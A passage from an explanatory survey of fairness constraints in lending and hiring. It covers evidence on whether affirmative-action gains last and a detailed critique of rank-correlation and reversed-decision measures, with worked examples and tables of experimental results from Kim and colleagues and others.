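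Jabbari and Wang ran a 100-round simulation of a million people with invented scores. Their policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than three alternatives: one that maximised immediate profit, one that kept the expected gap below a small limit, and one that forced it to zero in every round.

The proofs need much stronger assumptions than the simulation. One version requires borrowers to fail very rarely. If scores ran from 0 to 100 and the better-off group had a 10-point advantage among people whom loans would help, the chance of failure would have to be well below 10%, which rules out the applicant at 0.75. Another version allows more failures but updates scores only after many loans. If a success added two points and a failure removed two, each person would need more than 90 loans between updates to guarantee the result over 100 rounds.

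The policy also never lends to people whose scores would probably fall if they got a loan, and seven of the ten applicants are such people. Jabbari and Wang assume that these people are not the main source of the gap between the groups. If they are, investing in the others may leave most of the gap in place.

A lender may also misjudge whether a gap is closing, because it has to estimate how many rejected applicants were qualified. In work on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated qualification rate equals the error for its rejected members multiplied by the share rejected. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another are qualified. The lender rejects 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, and overestimates the qualification rate of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both. It will estimate overall rates of 47% and 63%, a gap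 of 16 points instead of 20.

### Whether gains last in practice

The best evidence on lasting effects comes from employers subject to affirmative action for a limited time. Under Executive Order 11246, larger firms with US government contracts must make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) uses records from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as their firms gained and lost contracts. Five years after the rule first applied to a workplace, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In the five years after the rule stopped applying, the share rose by another 0.8 points, and the effect was still visible more than a decade later.

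Miller found little sign that firms kept up their efforts because they hoped to win another contract. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never had one, and their gains lasted equally well whether or not they won another.

Better incentives for workers are also an unlikely explanation, because one firm's contract hardly changes the rewards for training across the labour market. Miller argues that firms improved how they found and assessed applicants, for example by hiring personnel specialists, developing job tests or building links with schools. Once firms had paid for these improvements, they had reason to keep using them. They did the opposite of the careless firm, which meets its interview quota without looking for strong candidates. Miller's evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive, and he cannot rule out others, such as employers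 changing their beliefs about Black workers.

In a patronizing equilibrium, an employer released from a quota would return to its stricter standard and hire fewer minority workers. Miller's contractors did not do this, which is evidence against that equilibrium in their case. But the executive order does not require equal selection rates, and the government reviewed only about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004, so firms may never have been under enough pressure to hire workers they considered unqualified. Miller also measures only how many Black workers firms employed and does not measure how well those workers performed.

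Courts imposed stricter quotas on police departments in the 1970s. After those quotas ended, the Black share of employees in these departments stopped growing but did not fall, according to a 2012 study by Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal that Conrad Miller cites.

More recent evidence on the executive order is less encouraging. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor) found no increase in the Black share of employees at firms that became subject to the order between 2001 and 2014. It found no benefit for other protected groups either, so the order produced no gains in those years that could have lasted.

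## Two measures: rank correlation and reversed decisions

Miller used 27 years of employment records to test whether gains from affirmative action lasted. A lender about to adopt a constrained score has no such records, and by the time it had them any damage would be done. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the scores themselves. The lender can score the same people with the constrained and unconstrained models and compare the results before it makes any loans, without knowing who would repay.

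A rank correlation measures how closely the two scores agree on the order of a group's members. A count of reversed decisions is the number of people the lender would select under one score and reject under the other. *Within-group fairness* (2023) and *Fairness Through Matching* (2025), which share a co-author, Yongdai Kim, use both kinds of comparison. Both papers assume that the unconstrained score ranks the members of each group correctly.

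### Spearman's rho

In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim and colleagues measure the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy with Spearman's rho. To compute it, the lender ranks the n members of a group by their unconstrained scores and again by their constrained scores. If d is the difference between a person's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

Rho is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. This formula assumes that no two people have the same score. If some do, the lender gives them the average of the ranks they share and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

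Kim and colleagues interpret a higher rho as a lower risk that a model will select people with low scores while rejecting others with high scores. If the lender applies one cutoff to the whole group, the constrained model can do this only by changing how it ranks the group's members.

They compute rho for each group separately, which matters because rho for the whole population can misrepresent how much the order within each group has changed. Suppose two groups are the same size, and every member of one scores above every member of the other under both models. If the constrained model shuffles each group at random, rho is about 0 within each group but still about 0.75 for the whole population. Conversely, if the lender raises every score in the disadvantaged group by the same amount, rho for the whole population may fall even though the order within each group is unchanged.

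### Kendall's tau

In *Within-group fairness*, Kim and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares people two at a time. They define it as

τ = share of pairs in the group that both scores put in the same order.

Tau is the chance that the constrained score ranks two randomly chosen members of the group in the same order as the unconstrained score. A score that is perfectly fair within groups has a tau of 1 in both groups.

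Most statisticians define the coefficient differently. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, use the common version, which subtracts the number of disagreeing pairs from the number of agreeing pairs and divides by the number of all pairs. When there are no ties,

usual tau = 2 × (share of agreeing pairs) − 1.

A random order gives 0.5 on the first definition and 0 on the second, and 0.75 on the first corresponds to 0.5 on the second. Anyone comparing results from the two papers has to convert them to the same definition.

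The conversion fails when there are ties, because the 2023 formula counts tied pairs as disagreeing. If a constrained score gave everybody the same number, the agreeing share would be 0, which the conversion would turn into −1, the value for a completely reversed order. The usual coefficient would be 0. The 2023 paper also reports the average of the two groups' values, which can hide a low value in one group. An average of 0.8 could mean 0.8 in both groups, or 1 in the advantaged group and 0.6 in the disadvantaged one.

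### Ten applicants and four places

The ten applicants from the earlier sections show what these numbers mean for a lender. Their unconstrained scores equal their true repayment probabilities, so the applicant at 0.95 has rank 1 and the applicant at 0.05 has rank 10. The lender gives its four loans to the top four applicants in the constrained ranking. Each row of the table is a different constrained ranking.

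| How the constrained ranking differs | Spearman's rho | Share of agreeing pairs | Usual Kendall's tau | Loans to people outside the true top four | Expected repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 4 and 5 swapped | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.956 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Ranks 9 and 10 swapped | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.956 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Ranks 1 and 10 swapped | 0.018 | 0.622 | 0.244 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Top four reversed, bottom six reversed | 0.455 | 0.533 | 0.067 | 0 | 3.2 |
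| Ranks 9 and 10 moved up to third and fourth | 0.418 | 0.733 | 0.467 | 2 | 2.0 |

The first two rows have the same rho, but only the first changes who gets a loan, with the applicant at 0.55 replacing the one at 0.65. Swapping any two neighbours in a group of ten gives a rho of 0.988, but this is the only one of the nine possible swaps that changes the lender's decisions. Both coefficients treat every part of the ranking alike, whereas a lender with four loans only needs to know who is in the top four.

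Swapping the strongest and weakest applicants also changes just one loan, but the change is costly, and rho falls almost to zero. Rho falls this far because it squares the differences in rank. One person who moves nine places adds 81 to the sum, as much as 81 people who each move one place. Kendall's tau falls less, because 28 of the 45 pairs are still in the right order.

Rank correlation is harder to defend in the last two rows. Reversing the order within the top four and within the bottom six changes no decisions. Moving the two weakest applicants into third and fourth place cuts the expected repayment rate from 80% to 50%, the same rate the lender would expect from choosing four applicants at random. Yet rho is nearly the same for both rankings, and Kendall's tau is clearly higher for the second, harmful one.

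With four places among ten people, a rho below 0.45 means that the decision has changed for at least one person, and only a rho of exactly 1 guarantees that it has changed for no one. For values in between, the lender has to compare who gets a place under each ranking.

Using the whole ranking can be useful because a lender's cutoff may change, and a developer often does not know how many people the institution will select. For example, a swap of ranks 9 and 10 would matter to a lender with nine loans to give. But when a lender knows its cutoff, rho is less informative than a measure that uses that cutoff.

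Weighting some ranks more heavily than others would help only if the weights suited the decision, and for lending they would have to be greatest around the cutoff. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) describes measures that weight position k by 1 / log₂(k + 1), because people looking at search results focus mostly on the top. First place then counts 1, fourth place 0.43 and ninth place 0.30. These measures compare how much attention whole groups receive, but a developer could apply the same weights to a rank correlation. A swap at the cutoff would then count for more than a swap at the bottom, but a swap of first and second place would count for even more, though both applicants get a loan either way.

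### Large groups

In a large group, many people can change places without any visible effect on rho. Suppose the k people just above the cutoff change places, as a block, with the k people just below it. Each of these 2k people moves k ranks, so the sum of d² is 2k³, and

ρ = 1 − 12k³ / (n × (n² − 1)) ≈ 1 − 12 × (k/n)³.

Suppose that, in a ranking of 10,000 people, the 100 just above the loan cutoff swap ranks with the 100 just below it. The rank correlation (rho) between the old and new rankings is 0.99999, which rounds to 1.000 at three decimal places. Yet the swap reverses 200 decisions, because 100 people lose a loan and 100 others get one.

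Whether this is a serious failure depends on what the lender is trying to detect. If true repayment probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the people who exchanged places differ by an average of one percentage point, so the lender can expect one extra default among those hundred loans. The hundred people who lost their loans may object, but the group's repayment record is hardly worse, so a very high rho accurately reflects the risk that Kim and colleagues wanted to measure.

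Larger exchanges are more troubling. Suppose a lender selects 2,000 of the 10,000, and the constrained score exchanges all of them with the next 2,000. Rho is still 0.90, even though none of the original borrowers gets a loan and the expected repayment rate falls from 90% to 70%, below the lender's break-even point of 80%.

Ranks also don't show how much people differ in repayment probability. In the exchange of 100 people, suppose instead that those just above the cutoff have a repayment probability of about 90% and those just below, about 30%. The lender would then expect 60 extra defaults instead of one, but rho would still be 0.99999.

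For this reason, Lazri, Brugere and colleagues (2023) use the scores themselves in *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness*. For each pair of people in the same group, they calculate the difference between the two scores, with a plus or minus sign to show who is ahead. They then measure the share of these pairs whose difference changes by more than a chosen tolerance under the constraint.

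An example with four loan applicants shows the problem. Two women have scores of 0.50 and 0.25, and two men, Carl and Dan, have scores of 0.75 and 0.50. A loan officer lowers Carl's score to 0.25, which gives both groups the same pair of scores and therefore equal selection rates at every cutoff. But Carl now ranks below Dan, although his application is stronger. The officer could have reached the same parity by giving Carl 0.50 and Dan 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.1, the measure is 50% for the officer's adjustment, because it changes one of the two within-group pairs too much, and 0% for the alternative.

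In the two exchanges of 100 people, the measure of Lazri and colleagues, with a tolerance of 0.05, gives 0% when the scores are evenly spread and about 4% when a wide gap separates the two blocks. It therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same rho. However, someone must choose the tolerance, and the measure counts a pair as mistreated even if the constraint only widens an existing gap. Like rho, it also does not reflect where the cutoff is.

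### When everyone in the group gets a bonus

A lender can harm a group without changing how its members rank. Suppose the lender keeps its cutoff at 0.8 but adds 0.5 to the score of each of the ten disadvantaged applicants. Some scores now exceed 1 and are no longer valid probabilities, but the lender only has to compare them with the cutoff. Seven applicants now qualify instead of two, but the order of the ten is unchanged, so rho and Kendall's tau are both 1.

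In Liu and colleagues' model, seven loans lower this group's average credit score by 2.6 points. The group's expected repayment rate also falls, from 90% with two loans to 65% with seven. If the lender added 0.8 to every score, it would approve all ten applicants and record a repayment rate of 50%, the same as choosing borrowers by lottery. If a higher rho is read as a lower risk, each of these policies carries the lowest possible risk.

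The bonus is a plausible case, since it has the same effect as the lower cutoff that led to seven loans under demographic parity. Goethals and colleagues note that tau is always 1 for methods that change the cutoffs but not the scores.

The 2023 paper describes such adjustments, which transform each group's scores without ever putting a lower-scoring member ahead of a higher-scoring one, as perfectly within-group fair. By the paper's own formula, this is true only if the transformation creates no ties. Apart from that, the description is reasonable, because within-group fairness concerns how a group's members fare relative to one another. It becomes misleading when someone treats the within-group fairness score as a measure of whether the group will acquire a bad record. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) makes a broader complaint of this kind, arguing that current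 fairness metrics neglect the possibility that enforcing parity will do long-term harm.

Rank correlation also doesn't reflect anything the lender does after computing the scores. Goethals and colleagues examine a method for equalized odds that changes some decisions by lottery within each group. The method may select a person with a low score over someone in the same group with a higher score. The scores do not change, so tau stays at 1.

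Suppose the lender keeps its two original borrowers and draws two more by lottery from the other eight applicants. This case is very close to that of the careless vendor in the original argument. The lender can expect 2.6 repayments from the four loans, compared with 3.2 if it had taken the next two applicants in order. An auditor with only the two sets of scores would find a perfect correlation between them.

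### Counting reversed decisions

Comparing decisions avoids some of these difficulties. In each group, some people may lose selection when the lender adopts the constrained score, and others may gain it. The 2023 paper starts from the shares of the group that do so:

- *lost* = share selected under the unconstrained score and rejected under the constrained one;
- *gained* = share rejected under the unconstrained score and selected under the constrained one.

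Its two-sided measure takes the smaller of the two shares in each group, and then the larger of the two groups' results:

max over both groups of min(lost, gained).

The smaller share is zero whenever all the changes in a group go in one direction. If a lender approves more members of the group and nobody loses a loan, no previously approved person has fallen behind a previously rejected one. If some people lose loans and others gain them, at least one has. For example, if the unconstrained lender approves the top two of the ten applicants and the constrained lender approves the second to the fifth, one person (10%) has lost a loan and three (30%) have gained one, so the smaller share is 10%.

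The two-sided measure can be zero even when a lender reaches parity by approving fewer people in both groups. Suppose an unconstrained lender approves two of ten disadvantaged applicants and seven of ten others, while a constrained lender approves one of ten in each group, so both selection rates are 10%. The measure is zero because nobody in either group has gained a loan.

Kim and colleagues therefore add a directional version for demographic parity:

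max(lost in the disadvantaged group, gained in the advantaged group).

The directional measure is based on the view that parity has an intended direction. If the disadvantaged group starts with the lower selection rate, a desirable model should raise that rate and lower the other group's. A decision changes in the wrong direction when a disadvantaged person is no longer selected or an advantaged person is newly selected. In the levelling-down example, one of the ten disadvantaged applicants loses a loan, so the directional measure is 10%.

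For equal opportunity, they apply the directional measure among people who would have the good outcome and the two-sided measure among people who would not. A lender would then need to know which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it could no longer make the comparison without outcomes. For constraints with no intended direction, such as equal error rates, they use the two-sided measure alone.

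The second measure in *Fairness Through Matching*, like the directional version, counts the disadvantaged people who lose selection and the advantaged people who gain it. Kim and colleagues treat a smaller count as a lower risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They report counts instead of shares, which makes datasets hard to compare. Ten reversals would be 5% of the 200 people in their smallest test set but less than 0.1% of the 15,086 in their largest.

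A single rule can cause both kinds of reversal. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) gives an invented example of an employer that hires on experience, in a population where men average 11 years of it and women 5. A developer trains a constrained model that must equalise hiring rates but may not use gender when it scores applicants. Hair length is a rough guide to gender, so the model gives higher scores to applicants with long hair. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lose jobs they would have had, and some long-haired men with little experience gain jobs, and the directional count includes both groups.

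### Changes in the total number selected

A count of reversals can also change just because the constrained model selects more or fewer people overall. Developers usually apply the same cutoff to both scores, often 0.5, without fixing how many people are selected. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (2023) gives an example of two constrained models that are equally accurate and equally fair between groups, although one accepts a third of applicants and the other accepts two thirds.

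Even if both models keep every group's members in the original order, the stricter one is more likely to reject disadvantaged people who were originally selected, and the more generous one is more likely to select advantaged people who were originally rejected. Either could have the higher count, and the difference would not reflect how well the models select within a group. In the extreme, a model that rejected everyone would have no advantaged gainers, and a model that accepted everyone would have no disadvantaged losers.

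Goethals and colleagues argue that most institutions can select only a roughly fixed share of applicants, and that researchers should adjust the cutoffs to a realistic share before comparing decisions. A lender that can fund 400 loans would then compare the 400 people each model would choose. This removes differences caused by the total number of loans, but not those caused by how the loans are split between groups, because parity is meant to move loans from one group to the other.

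### The people the count leaves out

The directional count does not include disadvantaged people who are newly selected, however low their scores. In the hiring example, it would not include a long-haired woman with hardly any experience who got a job because of her hair, even though the original argument from Dwork and colleagues is about people like her.

The next table shows the consequences for the ten applicants. The unconstrained lender approves the top two, and the constrained lender approves four.

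| Ranks of the four people approved | Lost a loan | Gained a loan | Two-sided measure | Directional count in this group | Expected repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 | 80% |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 | 77.5% |
| 1, 2, 9, 10 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1 | 70% |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 2 | 20% |

Both measures detect a vendor that rejects the two good applicants and lends to the four weakest. But a vendor that keeps the two good applicants and adds the two weakest gets a perfect result on both, as does a lender that made the best possible choices. The policy in the fourth row does less damage to the group's record than this second vendor, yet gets a worse result.

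One reasonable argument for leaving out the people who gain is that demographic parity is meant to raise the disadvantaged group's selection rate, so any model that does this must select some members the original model rejected. Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to meet such a constraint is to select the disadvantaged group's highest-scoring rejected members and reject the other group's lowest-scoring selected members. In the table, even the best policy has two gainers. Counting everyone who gained would penalise the constraint for its intended effect and still would not distinguish the first row from the third.

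The number of disadvantaged people who lose selection is also a direct test of a principle that many people would accept. Lipton and colleagues call it "do no harm", meaning that nobody in the disadvantaged group should lose a place because of a measure adopted to help that group.

The count of reversed decisions is not a good test for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whether the disadvantaged group acquires a bad record depends on which of its members receive loans, including those who newly gain them. When a disadvantaged person loses a loan, the group's record suffers only if the lender has lost a good borrower or replaced them with a weaker one. The count also includes advantaged people with low scores who gain loans and may well default. These cases are even less relevant, because the defaults go on the advantaged group's record.

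So leaving out all the gainers is a defensible way to measure harm to individuals, but not the risk that Kim and colleagues set out to measure. They describe that risk as selecting people with relatively low scores while others with relatively high scores are not selected. Approving ranks 1, 2, 9 and 10 fits that description exactly, but the count misses it because the people passed over, ranks 3 to 8, did not have loans before the change.

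The lender could find them with a different count, based on a second principle that Lipton and colleagues describe, rational ordering, under which each group's strongest members are selected first. For each group, the lender notes how many members the constrained model selects, takes the same number from the top of the group's unconstrained ranking, and counts the selected people who are not among them. For the five rows of the table, the results are 0, 1, 2, 1 and 4. Someone who gains a loan is now counted only if they overtook somebody with a better score. The lottery for two extra loans, which left both rank correlations at 1 and the directional count at 0, would give an average of 1.5.

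This count is still the same for the second and fourth rows, although the fourth has the lower repayment rate. The lender can distinguish them by subtracting the total unconstrained score of the people selected from that of the top four. The shortfall is 0.1 expected repayments in the second row and 0.4 in the fourth. For seven loans to the seven strongest applicants, both the count and the shortfall are zero, because the unconstrained ranking shows whom to approve first but not when another loan would do the group more harm than good.

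## What the experiments found

The researchers who measured rank agreement and reversed decisions used public datasets that record everyone's outcome. They trained one model with a fairness constraint and one without, then compared the two on people held out for testing. The dataset they use most, Adult, comes from the 1994 United States census, and the models predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. "Selecting" someone in Adult means only predicting a high income for them. Because the experiments did not follow real borrowers, they can show how each method changes rankings and decisions, but not whether a group later acquires a bad record.

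### Five ways to narrow the gap

The simplest method is a separate cutoff for each group, which leaves everyone's place within their group unchanged.

The other methods change the scores. In *Fairness Through Matching*, Kim and colleagues tested two penalties on the gap between groups. One adds the squared gap to the prediction error, and the other adapts Reduction, a method Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018.

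Adversarial training uses two models. The first predicts the outcome, and the second predicts each person's group from the first model's score. The developer trains the first model to predict the outcome well and to make the second model fail. Once the second model can do no better than chance, the scores carry no usable information about group membership. This procedure does not protect the order of scores within a group, since adding noise to everyone's score would also make the second model fail.

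In *Within-group fairness*, Kim and colleagues try to protect the order directly, by adding a third term to the quantity that the model minimises:

prediction error + λ × (gap between groups) + η × (penalty for broken order).

The last term grows when the constrained score puts two members of a group in the opposite order from the unconstrained score. A plain count of reversed pairs would jump as the model changed, making training difficult, so they use a smoother approximation. They also check 50,000 random pairs per group instead of every pair. For yes-or-no decisions, they penalise reversed decisions rather than reversed pairs, in either the two-sided or the directional form.

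### Matching people across groups

The fifth method, matching, starts from a mathematical observation. If a model gives two groups the same distribution of scores, one can pair each person in the first group with someone in the second who has the same score. Two models that both achieve parity may pair very different people. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the pairs first and then train the model to score paired people alike. Training repeats these steps:

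1. Draw a random batch of people from each group, with the same number in both.
2. Calculate the distance between every person in one batch and every person in the other, as the sum of the squared differences in their attributes.
3. Find the one-to-one matching with the smallest total distance. This is an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another, and a computer can solve it as a linear program.
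4. Score everyone with the current model and take the average absolute difference between the scores of matched people.
5. Adjust the model to reduce its prediction error plus λ times that average, then draw new batches.

This narrows the gap between groups because everyone in one batch has exactly one match in the other. If matched people's scores differ by 0.02 on average, the two groups' mean scores cannot differ by more than 0.02. Selection rates can still differ by more than that, as they can under any limit on mean scores.

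The proof holds for any matching, even one that pairs the strongest members of one group with the weakest of the other, so the protection against a bad choice of people comes from keeping the distances small, as in the fair affirmative action that Dwork and colleagues proposed. Squaring the differences removes one weakness of their version. Suppose two disadvantaged applicants have incomes of 20 and 40, and two others have 60 and 80. Pairing them in order gives two differences of 40, and pairing them crosswise gives differences of 60 and 20. Both totals are 80, but the squares add up to 3,200 for the ordered pairing and 4,000 for the crosswise one, so minimising the squared distance selects the ordered pairing.

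The protection is less certain with dozens of attributes, because the distance ignores how much each attribute matters for the outcome. Kim and colleagues rescale numerical attributes to run from 0 to 1 and turn each category into its own yes-or-no column. A difference in marital status adds 2 to the squared distance, while the largest difference in a numerical attribute adds only 1, so the method could match a strong applicant with a weak one who shares her marital status.

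A second version of the method adds a large amount to the distance between people with different outcomes, so it mostly pairs people who had the good outcome with each other. On the Adult dataset, this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 81.0% at one fairness level and from 82.6% to 83.0% at another. It also slightly narrowed the gap between men's and women's error rates. Kim and colleagues used the first version to measure the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

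### How much the order changes

Goethals and colleagues ran the widest comparison, testing seven methods on five datasets with default settings. Three of the methods act on finished scores and by construction leave the order within each group unchanged. The other four reordered people within groups, by very different amounts. Among women in the Adult dataset, Kendall's tau (1 for an unchanged order, 0 for a random one) was 0.78 for adversarial training and 0.73 for a method that adjusts the training data while trying to preserve everyone's rank within their group.

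The worst results came from a method that recodes people's data to hide their group. Among women in Adult, its tau was 0.002, so the new order was essentially unrelated to the old one. Its AUC among women, the chance of ranking a high earner above a low earner, was 0.501, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.811 for the unconstrained model. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method selected 0.5% of people in Adult and everyone in a Dutch census dataset. Selecting almost no one or everyone equalizes selection rates without requiring accurate scores. The order was equally random among men, so by the earlier argument neither group's record would suffer much by comparison with the other's.

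On data about law students and the bar exam, the Meta Fair Classifier almost reversed the ranking of non-white students, with a rank correlation (tau) of −0.87. Its overall AUC was 0.122. Reversing the scores would give 0.878, almost the same as the unconstrained model's 0.882, so the cause may be a simple error in how the software labelled the outcomes.

A moderate loss of agreement is harder to interpret. Adversarial training reordered women in the Adult dataset considerably, but the new rankings matched actual incomes better, with AUC rising from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. Retraining a neural network from a different random start would also reorder some people, even without a constraint, and the comparison has no baseline for this effect.

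The order penalty in *Within-group fairness* worked as Kim and colleagues intended. The table shows their results for neural networks, with the gap in mean scores held near 0.03. Agreement is the share of agreeing pairs, averaged over the two groups, so a random order would give 0.5.

| Dataset and outcome | Agreement, gap penalty only | Agreement, with order penalty | AUC, no constraint | AUC, gap penalty only | AUC, with order penalty |
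|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high income) | 0.805 | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.879 | 0.885 |
| Bank (customer opens a term deposit) | 0.671 | 0.761 | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Law school (passing the bar exam) | 0.640 | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.561 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.766 |

With only a gap penalty, the order in COMPAS was close to random. The order penalty raised agreement with the unconstrained score in all four datasets, including for simpler linear models. This was expected because the penalty trains the model to match the order of that score. The AUC, a more independent check because it uses actual outcomes, also rose every time, by about 0.01 on average. The predicted probabilities did not always improve. For the linear model on the law school data, the usual measure of error in probabilities rose from 0.450 to 0.557. Such an increase would matter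 to a lender, which has to compare an applicant's probability of repaying with its break-even point.

In the later study, Kim and colleagues used Spearman's rho to compare matching with three other methods. Each cell gives rho for the group they treat as disadvantaged, then for the other group.

| Method | Adult | German credit | Dutch census | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 0.935 / 0.987 | 0.996 / 0.997 | 0.940 / 0.922 | 0.958 / 0.978 |
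| Squared-gap penalty | 0.762 / 0.806 | 0.997 / 0.998 | 0.872 / 0.972 | 0.784 / 0.974 |
| Adversarial training | 0.876 / 0.979 | 0.986 / 0.986 | 0.659 / 0.693 | 0.603 / 0.505 |
| Matching | 0.968 / 0.989 | 0.993 / 0.995 | 0.973 / 0.991 | 0.964 / 0.979 |

Matching has the highest values in three of the four datasets. Its lead is clear in the Dutch data and among women in Adult, but in Bank it leads Reduction by only 0.006 and 0.001, well within the standard errors. In the German data it comes third, though all four methods barely change the order there. The low values for adversarial training in Bank have standard errors above 0.2 over five runs, so the method must have kept the order fairly well in some runs and scrambled it in others. A lender that trained such a model once could not rely on getting the average result.

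When a lender selects few people, even a rho of 0.968 allows large changes in who is selected. By the earlier formula for exchanged blocks, a model could swap all of the roughly 9% of women selected in Adult with the next 9% and still have a rho of about 0.99.

### Who gains and who loses a place

For the neural network on Adult, Kim and colleagues counted how many of 5,421 women and 10,860 men received a different classification under a demographic-parity penalty. The percentages below come from their counts.

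| Model | Women selected | Men selected | Women who lost selection | Men who gained selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 8.8% | 25.9% | – | – |
| Parity penalty only | 15.1% | 17.9% | 13 | 86 |
| Parity and two-sided penalty | 12.7% | 15.5% | 27 | 31 |
| Parity and directional penalty | 12.6% | 15.3% | 18 | 28 |

The directional penalty cut the number of men who gained selection from 86 to 28, while the number of women who lost it rose from 13 to 18. Kim and colleagues present this as an improvement, and the combined count did fall, from 99 to 46. But the penalty also made the model stricter. It selected 2,343 people instead of 2,765, and the number of newly selected women fell from 350 to 224. A stricter model would newly select fewer men even if it ranked them no better, so the counts do not show how much of the fall from 86 to 28 comes from better ranking.

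Adding the directional penalty raised accuracy in six of eight cases across the four datasets and two kinds of model. The largest loss was in the linear model for COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. Reversals remained common in that dataset, where the directional measure fell only from 15.3% to 14.5%. When the constraint was equal opportunity instead of parity, the penalty left the measure unchanged in several cases. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their smooth approximation, which can fall while the actual number of reversed decisions rises.

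In the matching study, Kim and colleagues made the same kind of count for their four methods. They held the methods at different fairness levels from those in the rank comparison (0.05 instead of 0.10 in Adult, for example), so a method's rho and its reversals usually come from different models. The Adult counts add up to 12,578 people, but the stated test set size is 15,086. The percentages here are calculated from the counts.

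| Model | Men selected | Women selected | Total selected | Men who gained selection | Women who lost selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 27.5% | 8.6% | 2,684 | – | – |
| Reduction | 20.3% | 14.7% | 2,326 | 22 | 13 |
| Squared-gap penalty | 1.6% | 6.1% | 384 | 2 | 104 |
| Adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.6% | 1,773 | 25 | 52 |
| Matching | 11.4% | 9.1% | 1,338 | 0 | 11 |

Matching has the fewest bad reversals, 11 compared with 35 for Reduction. Most of that difference comes from the 22 men whom Reduction newly selected. Matching selects only 11.4% of men, so it has little room to add new ones. The two methods deselected almost the same number of women, but Reduction newly selected 262 women and matching only 29.

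The directional count leaves out these newly selected women, but the published figures still limit how badly each method could have chosen. Of the 603 women Reduction selects, between 13 and 262 are outside the 603 with the highest unconstrained scores. Of the 372 women Matching selects, between 11 and 29 are outside the top 372. Matching added so few women that it could not have done much damage to women's record. Reduction might have chosen its 262 newcomers very well or very badly, and the counts are not enough to tell which.

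Matching does not always produce the fewest bad reversals. In the Dutch data, it made 10 and Reduction made 8. In the German data, the totals range from 3 to 7 among 200 people, which is too few to rank the methods.

The directional count has a problem on the Bank data, where it treats every change toward parity as an error. The group that Kim and colleagues treat as disadvantaged, defined by age, has only 175 people in the test set. The unconstrained model selects 25.7% of them and 10.8% of everyone else, so parity would require selecting fewer of the 175 or more of the others. Matching again has the lowest count, at 13, but it widens the gap from 15 points to about 22 because it still selects 25.7% of the small group and only 4.2% of the others. Kim and colleagues give the fairness level in this comparison as 0.04, which may refer to mean scores instead of selection rates.

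### Levelling down

In Adult, matching narrowed the gap in selection rates between men and women from 18.9 percentage points to 2.3. About 97% of the reduction came from selecting fewer men. If the lender had kept the total at 2,684 and selected the same share of each group, it would have selected 875 women, compared with 354 under the unconstrained model and 372 under matching. The squared-gap penalty did worse than matching. It selected fewer people from both groups, and women ended up with a higher rate than men only because hardly any men were selected.

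In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) work out when a constraint must cause such losses. They study the most accurate rule that satisfies a constraint, assuming that the lender knows the true probabilities, so their results are independent of the training method. The answer depends on whether the rule can use group membership.

If a rule can use a different cutoff for each group, the most accurate one that meets the fairness constraint lowers the disadvantaged group's cutoff and raises the other group's, so the disadvantaged group's selection rate never falls and the other group's never rises. Under demographic parity, the smaller group's cutoff moves further. Women make up about a third of the people in the Adult data, so if the cutoff for men rose from 0.50 to 0.60, the cutoff for women would fall to about 0.29, which would normally select many more women.

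The models in the matching study take group membership as an input, so this result applies to them. The squared-gap penalty reduced women's selection rate, and matching left it almost unchanged. Parity did not require the first outcome, and probably not the second. The fixed cutoff of 0.5 is a likely cause. About 24% of people in Adult have a high income, so a constraint that stops a model from separating people sharply pulls their scores towards that average, and fewer reach 0.5. Lowering the cutoff would restore the number selected.

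A group's record can worsen even when the lender selects accurately. Yang and colleagues also prove that when the rule can use group membership, the share of selected people who have the good outcome falls or stays the same in the disadvantaged group and rises or stays the same in the other. In the lending example with two groups of equal size, the unconstrained lender approved two of the ten disadvantaged applicants and seven of the ten others, with expected repayment rates of 90% and 91%. Under parity it approved the best three in each group, and the expected rates became 85% and 95%. The gap grew from 1 percentage point to 10 even though the lender ranked everybody perfectly. Someone who saw only those records could easily conclude that the disadvantaged group was a worse risk at any level of lending.

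If the rule cannot use group membership, both groups can lose places even under the most accurate rule. Suppose a lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with a 50% chance of repaying. The lender knows each applicant's occupation but not their sex.

| Occupation | Men | Women | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20 | 20 | 90% |
| Engineers | 40 | 10 | 55% |
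| Others | 40 | 70 | 10% |

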